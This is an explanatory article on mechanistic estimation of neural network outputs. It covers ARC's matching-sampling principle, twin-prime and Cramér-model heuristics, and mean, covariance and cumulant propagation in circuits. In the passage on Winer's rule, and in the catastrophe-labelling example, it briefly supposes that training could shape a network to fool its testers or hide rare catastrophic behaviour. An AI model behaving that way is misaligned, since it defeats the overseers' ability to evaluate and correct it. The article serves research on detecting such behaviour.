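# Heuristic assumptions in mechanistic estimates of neural network behaviour

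## What a mechanistic estimate is and where the unproved steps enter

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. A mechanistic estimate predicts how that function behaves on average by reasoning from the numbers inside the network rather than extrapolating from tests. Exact reasoning is infeasible for nearly every network of interest, so people who make these estimates rely on assumptions, such as that two quantities are unrelated, that a distribution is bell-shaped, or that a complicated function is close to a simple one. They have usually not proved these assumptions for the network they are studying, and a single calculation may use them many thousands of times.

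Most of the recent work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The style of reasoning is older than neural networks. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes its first example from number theory, where mathematicians estimate how common twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) are, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

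### The network and the question

The simplest networks in this literature are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of numbers by a table of fixed numbers, called weights, so that each entry in the new list is a weighted sum of the old entries. The layer then applies a simple function to each entry separately. This function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined by ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Training a network means adjusting its weights until the outputs are useful.

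In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) consider the estimation problem in its simplest form. They ask for the average output of a particular network, with its weights held fixed, when each entry of the input is drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The problem has to specify the input distribution because the same network can have a quite different average output under another one.

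The probability of an event can also be written as an average output, by adding a last step that returns 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Wu and colleagues add a step that returns 1 whenever a certain number inside the network exceeds 3.

In principle, one could compute the answer by running the network on every possible input. If the inputs are strings of n bits, this takes 2ⁿ runs, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

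### Sampling and its error

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, also called Monte Carlo estimation, which means running N random inputs through the network and averaging the results. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) equals the variance of the output divided by N. Wu and colleagues divide this error by the output variance, so sampling with N samples scores exactly 1/N on any network. Ten thousand samples give a score of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of one per cent of the output's standard deviation. Making the typical error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

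Sampling is very convenient because its error formula holds for any network with finite output variance, however complicated, and using it requires no understanding of the network. But sampling does badly on rare events. An event of small probability p gives an output with variance close to p, so N samples have a mean squared error of about p/N. Estimating zero without taking any samples has a squared error of p², which is smaller once p falls below 1/N.

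ARC wants an alternative to sampling because sampling can miss rare events. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) describes a scheme in which a second program labels each of an AI model's outputs catastrophic (1) or not (0), and the model is trained to lower the average label. If catastrophes are rare enough, sampling never finds one, and the model has nothing to learn from. But someone might read the structure of the labelling program and find that it returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to reach that figure, whereas sampling the conditions one at a time needs about three million. This example is only partly mechanistic, because it still samples each condition. The estimate also depends on the conditions being independent.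 If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

### Reasoning from structure

A mechanistic estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour already seen, according to the working rule Mike Winer of ARC gives in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). An estimator may not conclude that a network makes few errors on average just because it made few on 100 random inputs. Winer applies the rule to every object in the calculation, not just to the network as a whole. For example, an estimator that has used the weights to work out an approximate description of the activations at layer 4 may not draw 100 samples from that description, notice that two later neurons move together on those samples, and conclude that the neurons move together in general.

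An example from ARC shows how strict this is. A network takes n-bit inputs, and a first rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs, and all hundred return 1. A sampler would now answer 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.00000009 for n = 30. The average is the sum of all 2ⁿ outputs divided by 2ⁿ, and each check replaces one guessed 0 in that sum with a known 1, leaving the guesses for the other inputs unchanged.

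If the network always returns 1, this answer is terrible and the sampler's is right. ARC accepts this. It believes that such a network would have some short explanation for why it always returns 1, and that the estimator may answer 1 only once it has that explanation. Christiano and colleagues also grant that a thousand random tests with the same result are better evidence than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked consideration could overturn them. They object that the tests don't explain the result. Sampling would give the same average even if somebody had scrambled the program until its workings were unrecognisable.

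The answer 100/2ⁿ also rests on an assumption, that the outputs on different inputs are unrelated. So Winer's rule bans the assumption that checked cases are representative, but leaves the estimator to rely on others about how the computation is structured. Winer's reason for preferring those is that training has optimised the network's weights to look good to the people testing it, and quite possibly to fool them. That seems right, but inputs drawn at random from the true distribution are representative with high probability, however the network was produced. The worry applies when the dangerous behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample, or when the network will later receive inputs of a different kind.

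ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Checking whether a method avoids random sampling is only a rough test, which can wrongly include or exclude methods. Christiano and colleagues point out that one can pick test inputs with a fixed, random-looking formula and average the results, which involves no randomness but is still effectively sampling. A mechanistic estimator can also choose at random which inputs to examine closely, as long as it draws no conclusions from them about the rest.

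### Exact identities, proved bounds and heuristic assumptions

A mechanistic estimate is a chain of steps, and the steps differ in how far one can trust them.

Some steps in a mechanistic estimate are exact identities. The most useful is linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on each other. If two activations average 3 and 5, and a neuron in the next layer computes twice the first minus the second, that neuron averages 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. Multiplying by the weights therefore introduces no new error into the averages.

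Other steps rest on proved bounds. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so its average is not negative either. Christiano and colleagues think a good estimator should never return a negative estimate when given a proof that the quantity is at least zero. Bounds are safe but often too loose to be useful. In the example of the three conditions, the one-in-a-million figures alone imply only that the probability of catastrophe is between zero and one in a million.

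The remaining steps rely on heuristic assumptions. Winer uses "heuristic" for "a quantitative approximation made without necessarily having a rigorous justification for it", and adds that mechanistic estimates typically chain many of these together. (In the 2022 paper, "heuristic" was the name for the whole style of estimation, which ARC now calls mechanistic.) In an MLP, the assumptions enter mainly at the ReLU. A number that is always 0 and a number that is −1 or +1 with equal chance have the same average, but after a ReLU the averages are 0 and 1/2. The average input therefore doesn't determine the average output, so the estimate also needs a guess about the shape of the input distribution.

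Winer names independence, Gaussian distributions and low-degree polynomials as typical assumptions. A two-neuron network can show what each one leaves out. Let x be a standard Gaussian input, and let the neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x).

The presumption of independence sets the average of a product equal to the product of the averages, E[ab] = E[a]·E[b], which ignores any correlation between a and b. Here a and b each average about 0.40, so the estimate for the average of their product is 0.16. The true average is 0, because whenever one is positive the other is zero.

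Treating a distribution as Gaussian keeps its means, variances and covariances but discards the rest of its shape, such as skew and hard limits. For example, the activation a is exactly zero half the time and never negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be negative about a quarter of the time.

Replacing a function with a low-degree polynomial discards its sharp corners and fine detail. The best straight-line approximation to ReLU, measured by mean squared error over x, is roughly 0.40 + 0.5x. At x = −2, this line gives −0.6, while ReLU gives 0. Adding higher-degree terms improves the approximation, and Hermite expansions are a systematic way to add them.

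These assumptions are defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable given current information but a further argument can overturn them. For example, anyone who notices that a and b come from the same x will drop the estimate of 0.16.

A heuristic step can still be accurate. The activations in a real network are almost never exactly Gaussian, but treating them as Gaussian may introduce very little error. Wu and colleagues, for example, prove that the error of their method is small on average over random weights, for very wide networks with polynomial activation functions. For ReLU they have measurements and expect that a proof would be possible with more effort. Neither the theorem nor the measurements guarantee that the error is small for any particular network with trained weights.

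### Means, covariances and cumulants

The numbers that an estimator carries from layer to layer are mostly statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean. The second-order cumulant of two quantities is their covariance, E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y], which is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. When the two means are right, the covariance is exactly the error introduced by presuming independence. For a and b above, it is 0 − 0.16 = −0.16. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

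A third-order cumulant is the part of the average of a product of three variables that their means and covariances don't account for. Let X and Y be two independent fair coin flips, scored +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Each of the three averages 0. Each pair has covariance 0, and knowing one variable doesn't help in guessing another. Yet XYZ always equals 1, because Z equals XY and is either +1 or −1. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is therefore 1, but an estimator that tracked only means and covariances would put the average of XYZ at 0.

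Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. A layer with 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 covariances (counting each pair in both orders) and almost 17 million third-order cumulants. An estimator can track only some of these, and setting the rest to zero is a heuristic assumption. Christiano and colleagues regard it as the natural extension of the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

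### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has held that a mechanistic estimate should do at least as well as sampling with the same compute before anyone relies on it. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible, given suitable advice about the network.

In more detail, fix a tolerance ε and compare with sampling that uses 1/ε² inputs, so that ε = 0.01 means 10,000 of them. Write A for the network's true average output, V for the variance of its output and G for the mechanistic estimate. The first version of the principle in ARC's post claims that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a piece of advice, such that the estimator runs in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, is mechanistic, and satisfies

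(G − A)² ≤ ε² · V.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. The advice can be at most a constant times as long as the description of the weights.

The estimator is given advice because some networks have structure that it could not be expected to find in the time allowed. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that returns 0 or 1. A simple argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, and about 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Suppose this is because only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 ways to set them. Good advice would say that only those ten bits matter. The 49 per cent is an accident with no further explanation, and the estimator finds it by running all 1,024 cases. If there is time for only 512, it runs those and assumes an average of 0.5 for the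 rest, which leaves a squared error of the same order as sampling's. This is why the principle is that an estimator can match sampling, not that it can beat it. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks.

There is a hole in this first version. The advice could simply be the number A, and the estimator could copy it out. ARC closes the hole by giving the network a second input c, the context, and asking for the average output in a context chosen at random after the advice is fixed. The estimate, the average and the variance now all depend on c, and the requirement becomes

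E[(G(c) − A(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[V(c)],

where both expectations run over random contexts. With a context of even a few hundred bits, a table listing the answer for each one would be far longer than the advice may be, so the advice has to hold something more general. The error needs to be small only on average over contexts. A context could itself encode an arbitrary program, and since the advice cannot depend on c, demanding accuracy in every case would mean estimating the worst possible program with no help.

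Random networks are the easiest case in which to test the principle, because the context is the full set of weights and the advice is empty. The general principle remains a conjecture. Wu and colleagues call it bold, because it would imply that one can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies. The principle is also not fully formal, because "mechanistic" has no definition. Without the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic, ordinary sampling would meet the conditions on time and average error. ARC replies that its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. That may well be enough within one organisation, though an outsider could dispute whether a given algorithm qualifies.

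Even so, the principle provides a test that heuristic methods had lacked. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including linearity and respect for proofs, but said they knew of no estimator with all of them. Researchers still had to judge largely by intuition whether a particular estimate was good enough. Now they can give a mechanistic method and a sampler the same computing budget and compare their errors. The comparison tests all of a method's assumptions together, so a good result may hide errors that cancel, and an average over many networks may hide a few on which the method fails badly. ARC says the comparison has already been useful in practice. According to its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm in the 2026 paper is a form of one that ARC had published in 2022, and ARC found the details that made it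 accurate only after setting out to beat sampling.

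## Counting primes as if they were random

Prime numbers are a good test of the presumption of independence, because some estimates about them use no other heuristic assumption and computers can check the answers up to very large numbers. Whether a particular number is prime is not random, so the probabilities in this section describe either a number picked at random from a range or how confident someone should be before working out the answer.

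### The twin prime estimate

Christiano and colleagues estimate how many numbers x up to N have x and x + 2 both prime. The prime number theorem implies that a random x up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same is true of x + 2. Nobody can calculate the chance that both are prime, so they presume the two are independent and multiply, which gives 1/ln²N. Across all N numbers, the estimate is N/ln²N twin prime pairs. For N = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 5,239 and the true count is 8,169.

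Part of the shortfall comes from applying 1/ln N, the density of primes close to N, to the whole range, rather than from assuming independence. Primes are denser lower down. About one number in seven is prime near 1,000, compared with about one in fourteen near 1,000,000. Using the density at each x, which means integrating 1/ln²x from 2 to N, raises the estimate to about 6,247.

The rest of the shortfall comes from the presumption of independence, because x and x + 2 are related. If they were unrelated, both would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact they are always odd together or even together, so both are odd half the time, and the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. For unrelated numbers, the chance that 3 divides neither is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But 3 divides x when x leaves remainder 0, and divides x + 2 when x leaves remainder 1, so only one remainder in three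 is safe. The estimate should therefore shrink by a factor of (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, the factor is

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

This factor is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and quickly approaches 1 as p grows. Multiplying all these factors by the 2 from even numbers gives 2C₂ ≈ 1.32, where C₂ ≈ 0.660 is the twin prime constant. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured the corrected formula, and *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (Caldwell, 2021) compares it with the true counts.

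| Estimate of twin prime pairs below 1,000,000 | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, N/ln²N | 5,239 | −36% |
| Independence, density integrated | 6,247 | −24% |
| Corrected, 2C₂N/ln²N | 6,917 | −15% |
| Corrected, density integrated | 8,248 | +1% |

The corrected estimate is still heuristic because it assumes that x and x + 2 are unrelated apart from their divisibility by particular primes, which nobody has proved either. But the estimate becomes more accurate as N grows. At N = 10¹⁵ there are about 1.18 trillion pairs, and the integrated estimate is off by less than one part in a million.

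Much less has been proved. Maynard (2019), in *On the Twin Prime Conjecture*, reports that the best proved upper bound on the number of twin primes, for large N, is a little under 3.4 times the estimate. As for a lower bound, nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

### The same argument for neighbouring numbers

The only primes of the form x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Each number is still prime with probability about 1/ln N, however, so multiplying the probabilities again gives an estimate of N/ln²N, or 5,239 pairs below one million.

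Correcting for small primes would have revealed this error. The chance that 2 divides neither x nor x + 1 is zero, so the correction factor and the corrected estimate are both zero. But there is no sign of a problem in the uncorrected argument, which is the same one that gave a decent first guess for twin primes.

The expected number of pairs, N/ln²N, grows without limit as N grows. If we also assume that different pairs are independent of each other, then infinitely many pairs exist with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that the same reasoning gives this conclusion both for twin primes, where nearly everyone believes it, and for neighbouring numbers, where it is false.

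### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues draw a distinction between two ways in which such an estimate can go wrong.

One is chance. The simple estimate gives about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100. If the pairs behave like independent rare events, the probability of finding none is 37 per cent, and the probability of four or more is about 2 per cent. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. This is a little surprising, but less so after the 2C₂ correction, which raises the expected number to about 1.6 and the probability of four or more to about 7 per cent.

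The other is defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a relationship between the events that changes the estimate completely. The stated probability covers only chance. The "probability 1" for neighbouring primes correctly accounted for the chance of an unlucky run if the events were independent, but the calculation did not test whether they were. A probability from an argument like this always rests on the unstated assumption that no important relationship remains unnoticed, and the argument does not estimate how likely that assumption is to be true.

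Some overlooked relationships are harder to spot than the evenness of every second number. Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence to Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ by treating "x is a sum of two nth powers" and "x is an nth power" as unrelated. For n = 4, this gives a 2.8 per cent chance that any solution in positive whole numbers exists, and checking small cases quickly lowers that chance. For n = 3, it gives probability 1 that a solution exists, but only about three solutions are expected for a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none. Under the heuristic, the chance of this result is about 5 per cent, which is suspicious but not decisive.

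The true number of solutions for n = 3 is zero. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. The heuristic treated solutions of different sizes as independent, but large solutions exist if and only if small ones do. Accounting for this changes the probability from 1 to 0.

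### The track record

We can't tell from the argument itself how likely it is to be overturned, but we can look at how often similar arguments have held up. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a probabilistic heuristic argument they would consider convincing for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90 per cent. They warn against taking the figures too seriously because, without a formal definition of a valid heuristic argument, they had no good way to limit their own bias or to measure how often somebody could produce an equally convincing argument for something false.

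The problems are also unsolved, so the 75 per cent measures how often such arguments are available, not how often they are right. The figure is consistent with the view of the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Schneider (2026) quotes as saying that random models let number theorists confidently predict the answers to a large proportion of their open problems.

Cases that mathematicians have since settled are better evidence, though only anecdotal. One of them supports the heuristic. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence suggests infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

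Caldwell recounts another case, in which two plausible conjectures by Hardy and Littlewood turned out to be incompatible. The first, which generalises the twin prime conjecture, is that any pattern of spacings that divisibility doesn't rule out occurs infinitely often among the primes. The second is that, far enough out, a stretch of k consecutive numbers never contains more primes than the first k numbers do, which sounds reasonable because primes thin out. In 1972 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that at least one is false. Tony Forbes found an explicit pattern that shows why. It fits 4,954 numbers into a span of 48,098 and divisibility doesn't rule it out, but there are fewer than 4,954 primes below 48,098.

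Most mathematicians now think the second conjecture is the false one, even though it held in checks for every k up to 500. So they trust the argument from independence, with its corrections for small primes, over the observation that primes thin out and much numerical evidence. They are probably right, but nobody has proved it, and Hensley and Richards suspected that nobody would ever find a stretch of numbers that violates the second conjecture.

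### Cramér's model and Maier's theorem

In the 1930s Harald Cramér turned the presumption of independence into an explicit model. He replaced the primes with a random set that includes each whole number n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If the random set has some property with probability 1, one guesses that the primes have it too.

The model has an obvious flaw: half of its "primes" are even. It therefore gives the uncorrected estimate N/ln²N for twin primes. Mathematicians knew this and corrected for it where they had to. But *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* (Pintz, 2007) describes how, for about fifty years, they generally believed the model was reliable for questions about longer stretches of numbers, where divisibility by small primes ought to average out.

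The errors in Cramér's model don't always average out. An interval of length (ln x)³ starting at x should contain about (ln x)² primes. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 53,000 primes among 12 million numbers. In Cramér's model, the percentage by which any such interval misses its expected count shrinks towards zero as x grows, with probability 1. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the real primes. However large x gets, some of these intervals have too many primes by at least a fixed percentage, and others have too few. The same is true for any power higher than the cube.

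The cause is again divisibility by small primes. Of the ten numbers that follow any multiple of 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, only the first has no factor among these four primes, whereas an average run of ten contains about 2.3 such numbers. A similar imbalance occurs on a larger scale with the product of all the primes up to some limit z. The numbers with no prime factor up to z form a pattern that repeats with a period equal to this product. Just after each multiple of the product, a stretch of suitable length contains more or fewer of them than average by a fixed percentage. Every prime bigger than z is one of these numbers, and primes are about equally common among them everywhere, so the stretch tends to have a surplus or shortage of primes too.

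Andrew Granville repaired Cramér's model by building this pattern in. His version first removes every number with a prime factor up to z. It then includes each remaining number at random, with a probability high enough to restore the overall density of 1/ln n. The repaired model gives the right correction factors for twin primes and other patterns, and it is consistent with Maier's theorem. It also gives a different estimate of the largest gaps between neighbouring primes near x, which are about ln²x in Cramér's model but at least about 1.12 ln²x in Granville's (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019, *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*). Nobody has proved either figure for the real primes.

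Pintz found a second failure, which Granville's repair does not fix. It concerns the count of primes up to x, with each prime p weighted by ln p. In Cramér's model, this count typically misses its expected value by about √(x ln x). The error for the real primes depends on the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture closely tied to how evenly the primes are spread, but the model is wrong either way. If the hypothesis is true, the typical error is only about √x, so the real primes are more regular than random ones. If it is false, the error is sometimes much larger than the model allows. Pintz also proved that no model of this kind can get the error right while choosing its members independently, unless the numbers it chooses from are almost exactly the primes. Cramér himself published the √x result in 1920, some fifteen years before his model.

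Neither failure affects estimates of ordinary totals much. Maier's intervals are a very small fraction of all intervals of their length, and an error of √(x ln x) is tiny compared with x. Assuming independence, with a few corrections, gave good averages here but wrong predictions for unusual intervals and for the size of the model's errors. The wrong error size matters if someone wants to use the model to judge how precise an estimate is.

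### The Liouville function

Winer uses another example from number theory to apply his rule against extrapolating from checked cases. The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ(n) over all n up to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

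A sampler computes λ at m random numbers and divides the sum of the values by m. Winer's mechanistic estimator is based on the assumption that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its first estimate is 0. If it then computes λ at m numbers, it divides the sum of the values by 2³⁰, just as ARC's estimator for n-bit inputs divided by 2ⁿ. If 10,000 values add up to 120, the sampler's estimate is 0.012 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.0000001.

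If the values of λ behave like independent coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than sampling. The sum of 2³⁰ random signs typically has a size of about √(2³⁰) = 2¹⁵, so the true average would be about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003, away from 0. Sampling 10,000 numbers has a typical error of 0.01, which is more than 300 times the error from answering 0. The mechanistic estimator's checks would also help little, since computing half of all the values would cut its typical error by only about 30 per cent.

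All this depends on the two assumptions. Winer says the first, that λ averages to zero, is provable, which is correct in the limit of large N. Winer also says the second, independence, is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Here Winer mixes up two different statements.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the size of the sum: λ(1) + … + λ(N) grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε), for every ε > 0. This is roughly how a sum of random signs would behave, but a sum can be small without the individual values being unrelated. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … never has a sum larger than 1, yet each value determines the next. Squaring the sum makes the difference clear, because

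(λ(1) + … + λ(N))² = the sum of λ(i)λ(j) over all pairs i, j.

A small sum therefore means that the products cancel over all pairs taken together, but numbers a fixed distance apart could still tend to have the same sign. Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured that they don't. In its simplest form, his conjecture is that the average of λ(n)λ(n + 2) tends to zero. Maynard lists this as unproved, although Tao has proved a weaker version that gives each n a weight of 1/n. There is no known proof that the Riemann hypothesis implies Chowla's conjecture.

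The Riemann hypothesis is close to what Winer's first estimate of 0 needs, although it describes growth as N increases and guarantees nothing about N = 2³⁰. Dividing by 2³⁰ after checking m values needs a stronger assumption. If λ(n) and λ(n + 2) tended to agree, each checked value would be evidence about its unchecked neighbours, and a good estimator would have to use that evidence. Winer accepts that his estimator could perform terribly without advice pointing out such a pattern.

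## Circuits, and how errors build up along a chain of estimates

The twin prime estimate relies on only a few independence assumptions, and number theorists know which small primes to correct for. An estimate for a neural network may rely on such assumptions at thousands of steps that nobody has examined individually. Christiano and colleagues study this problem in circuits, which are simple computations with many steps. A circuit is a list of nodes, the last of which is the output. Each node is an input, a constant, or a gate that applies a simple operation to two earlier nodes.

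### Independence at every gate

In a boolean circuit, every value is 0 or 1, and the gates are logical operations such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are independent fair coin flips. The simplest algorithm goes through the nodes in order and gives each one a probability of being 1, starting with 1/2 for each input. If two nodes have probabilities s and t, their AND gets st, and their OR gets 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t). Their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, gets s(1 − t) + t(1 − s). This takes about as long as running the circuit once.

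In an example from the 2022 paper, a circuit with three inputs ends in an XOR of two AND gates. The algorithm gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of returning 1, so its estimate for the circuit's output is 30/64, or about 0.47. But the AND gates share an input and tend to give the same output. The circuit returns 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, so the true probability is 0.25.

The error can be much larger when a circuit uses the same value many times. Suppose a circuit makes ten copies of one fair bit and returns 1 only if all ten are 1. The copies are always equal, so the output is 1 half the time. Assuming the copies are independent gives an estimate of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. Accounting for the equality of two copies would double this to 1/512, and the estimator would have to account for nine such equalities to reach the correct value of 1/2.

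*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) gives a more natural example, the number of valid Sudoku grids. A valid grid must satisfy 27 constraints, since every row, column and three-by-three box has to contain each digit exactly once. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid, and nine random digits satisfy a given constraint with probability about 1 in 1,070. Treating the constraints as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. The true number is about 6.7 × 10²¹, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 10²⁶, or roughly a factor of 9 per constraint.

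Wu's improved version starts from grids in which every box is already valid, but it still gives only about 15,000. A much better estimate comes from presuming independence in a different place. One can count exactly the ways to fill three side-by-side boxes so that their rows are valid too, and then presume only that valid rows and valid columns are independent, given valid boxes. This gives 6.66 × 10²¹, within 0.2 per cent of the true number.

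Presuming independence at every gate can also work well on a long chain. SHA-256 is a hash function, a complicated circuit that scrambles its input into 256 bits that look random. The simple algorithm estimates that practically every intermediate value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the output bits are independent, and the outputs for different inputs are too, there is a 63 per cent chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. Christiano and colleagues say that an argument for greatly revising the underlying probabilities would be a major development in cryptanalysis. However, cryptographers designed SHA-256 to have no exploitable correlations, which is not an aim of neural network training.

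### Propagating means and covariances

In an arithmetic circuit the values are real numbers, and the gates add or multiply. The inputs here are independent standard Gaussians, and the goal is to estimate the average output. The following small circuit has two inputs, z₁ and z₂:

p = (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), q = p·z₂, r = q·z₂.

Christiano and colleagues use the product p to compare their algorithms. The extra products q and r show what happens further along the chain.

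Mean propagation keeps one number for each node, its estimated mean. An input has mean 0 and a constant has its own value. The rules for gates are

- sum: E[a + b] = E[a] + E[b]
- product: E[ab] = E[a]·E[b].

The sum rule is exact, by linearity of expectation. The product rule treats the covariance of a and b as zero. With n nodes, the amount of computation is proportional to n. In the example, z₁ + z₂ has mean 0 and 1 + z₂ has mean 1, so the estimate for p is 0, as are the estimates for q and r. The true mean of p is 1, because multiplying out the brackets produces a z₂² term, which has mean 1.

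The simplest failure of this kind occurs at a single gate. Let x be a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its mean is 0, so mean propagation estimates the mean of x·x as 0 × 0 = 0, although x·x is always 1. Tracking the covariance of x with itself corrects the estimate. This covariance is the variance of x, which is 1, so E[x·x] = 0 × 0 + 1 = 1.

Covariance propagation tracks the variance of every node and the covariance of every pair. For a sum, if j is any earlier node, the new values are

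- Cov(a + b, j) = Cov(a, j) + Cov(b, j)
- Var(a + b) = Var(a) + 2·Cov(a, b) + Var(b).

These rules are exact too. For a product, the rules are

- E[ab] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)
- Cov(ab, j) = Cov(a, j)·E[b] + Cov(b, j)·E[a]
- Var(ab) = Var(a)·Var(b) + Cov(a, b)² + 2·Cov(a, b)·E[a]·E[b] + Var(a)·E[b]² + Var(b)·E[a]².

The rule for the mean of a product introduces no new error. The other two are correct if the nodes involved are jointly Gaussian, but in general they omit third- and fourth-order cumulants. Christiano and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption partly by maximum entropy, since among all distributions with the given means and covariances, the Gaussian adds the least further information. They also see no reason to expect departures from it to bias the estimate in a particular direction. The amount of computation grows as n².

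On the example circuit, z₁ + z₂ and 1 + z₂ have covariance 1, so the estimate for p is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. The estimate for q is also 1, and both are correct. But the estimate for r is 1, while the true value is 3, because r contains the term z₂⁴, whose mean is 3.

Two circuits that compute the same function can also get different estimates. For z⁴, covariance propagation gives 1 if the circuit computes ((z·z)·z)·z, and 3, the right answer, if it computes (z·z)·(z·z).

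### Tracking fewer pairs or larger groups

Most covariances in a big circuit may be small, so sparse covariance propagation tracks only a chosen list of pairs and sets the rest to zero. The update rules are the same, and the running time falls to about n plus the number of pairs on the list. The list is a simple form of advice. Three of the 21 possible pairs are enough to get p right: z₂ with itself, z₂ with 1 + z₂, and 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂. The algorithm computes each of these covariances from the one before, so removing the middle pair returns the estimate for p to 0, even though the last pair is still on the list.

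Cumulant propagation goes in the other direction and tracks larger groups of nodes. Write κ(a, S) for the joint cumulant of a node a and a group of other nodes S. The rules are

- sum: κ(a + b, S) = κ(a, S) + κ(b, S)
- product: κ(ab, S) = κ(a, b, S) + the total of κ(a, S₁)·κ(b, S₂) over all ways to split S into two groups S₁ and S₂, either of which may be empty.

(The product rule in the paper's pseudocode has a misprint: *a* appears in both factors.) The rules for means and covariances are the special cases in which S is empty or has one member. Both rules are exact if the cumulants on the right-hand side are exact, but the algorithm sets every cumulant it isn't tracking to zero.

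In the example, covariance propagation leaves out the cumulant κ(p, z₂, z₂). Two of the four ways to split the pair (z₂, z₂) contribute 1 each and the other two contribute 0, so the cumulant is 2. Including it raises the estimate for r from 1 to 3.

| Method | Estimate for p | Estimate for q | Estimate for r | Values to track for 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
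| Covariance propagation | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 500,000 |
| Cumulants up to order three | 1 | 1 | 3 | about 168 million |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 3 | |

Tracking all cumulants up to order k takes at least nᵏ operations, so a list of chosen groups is much more useful for higher cumulants than for covariances. Christiano and colleagues say that tracking higher cumulants kept improving their estimates in practice, but they published no experiments.

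### Estimates that cannot be true

Cumulant propagation has nearly all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want from an estimator. It lacks only respect for proofs, since it often gives a negative estimate for the average of a square.

Missing covariances are one cause. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to zero gives

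E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

Because both variables follow Y so closely, the missing covariance between them must be at least 0.62. The seemingly neutral guess of zero therefore contradicts the values the estimator already has. The maximum entropy guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42.

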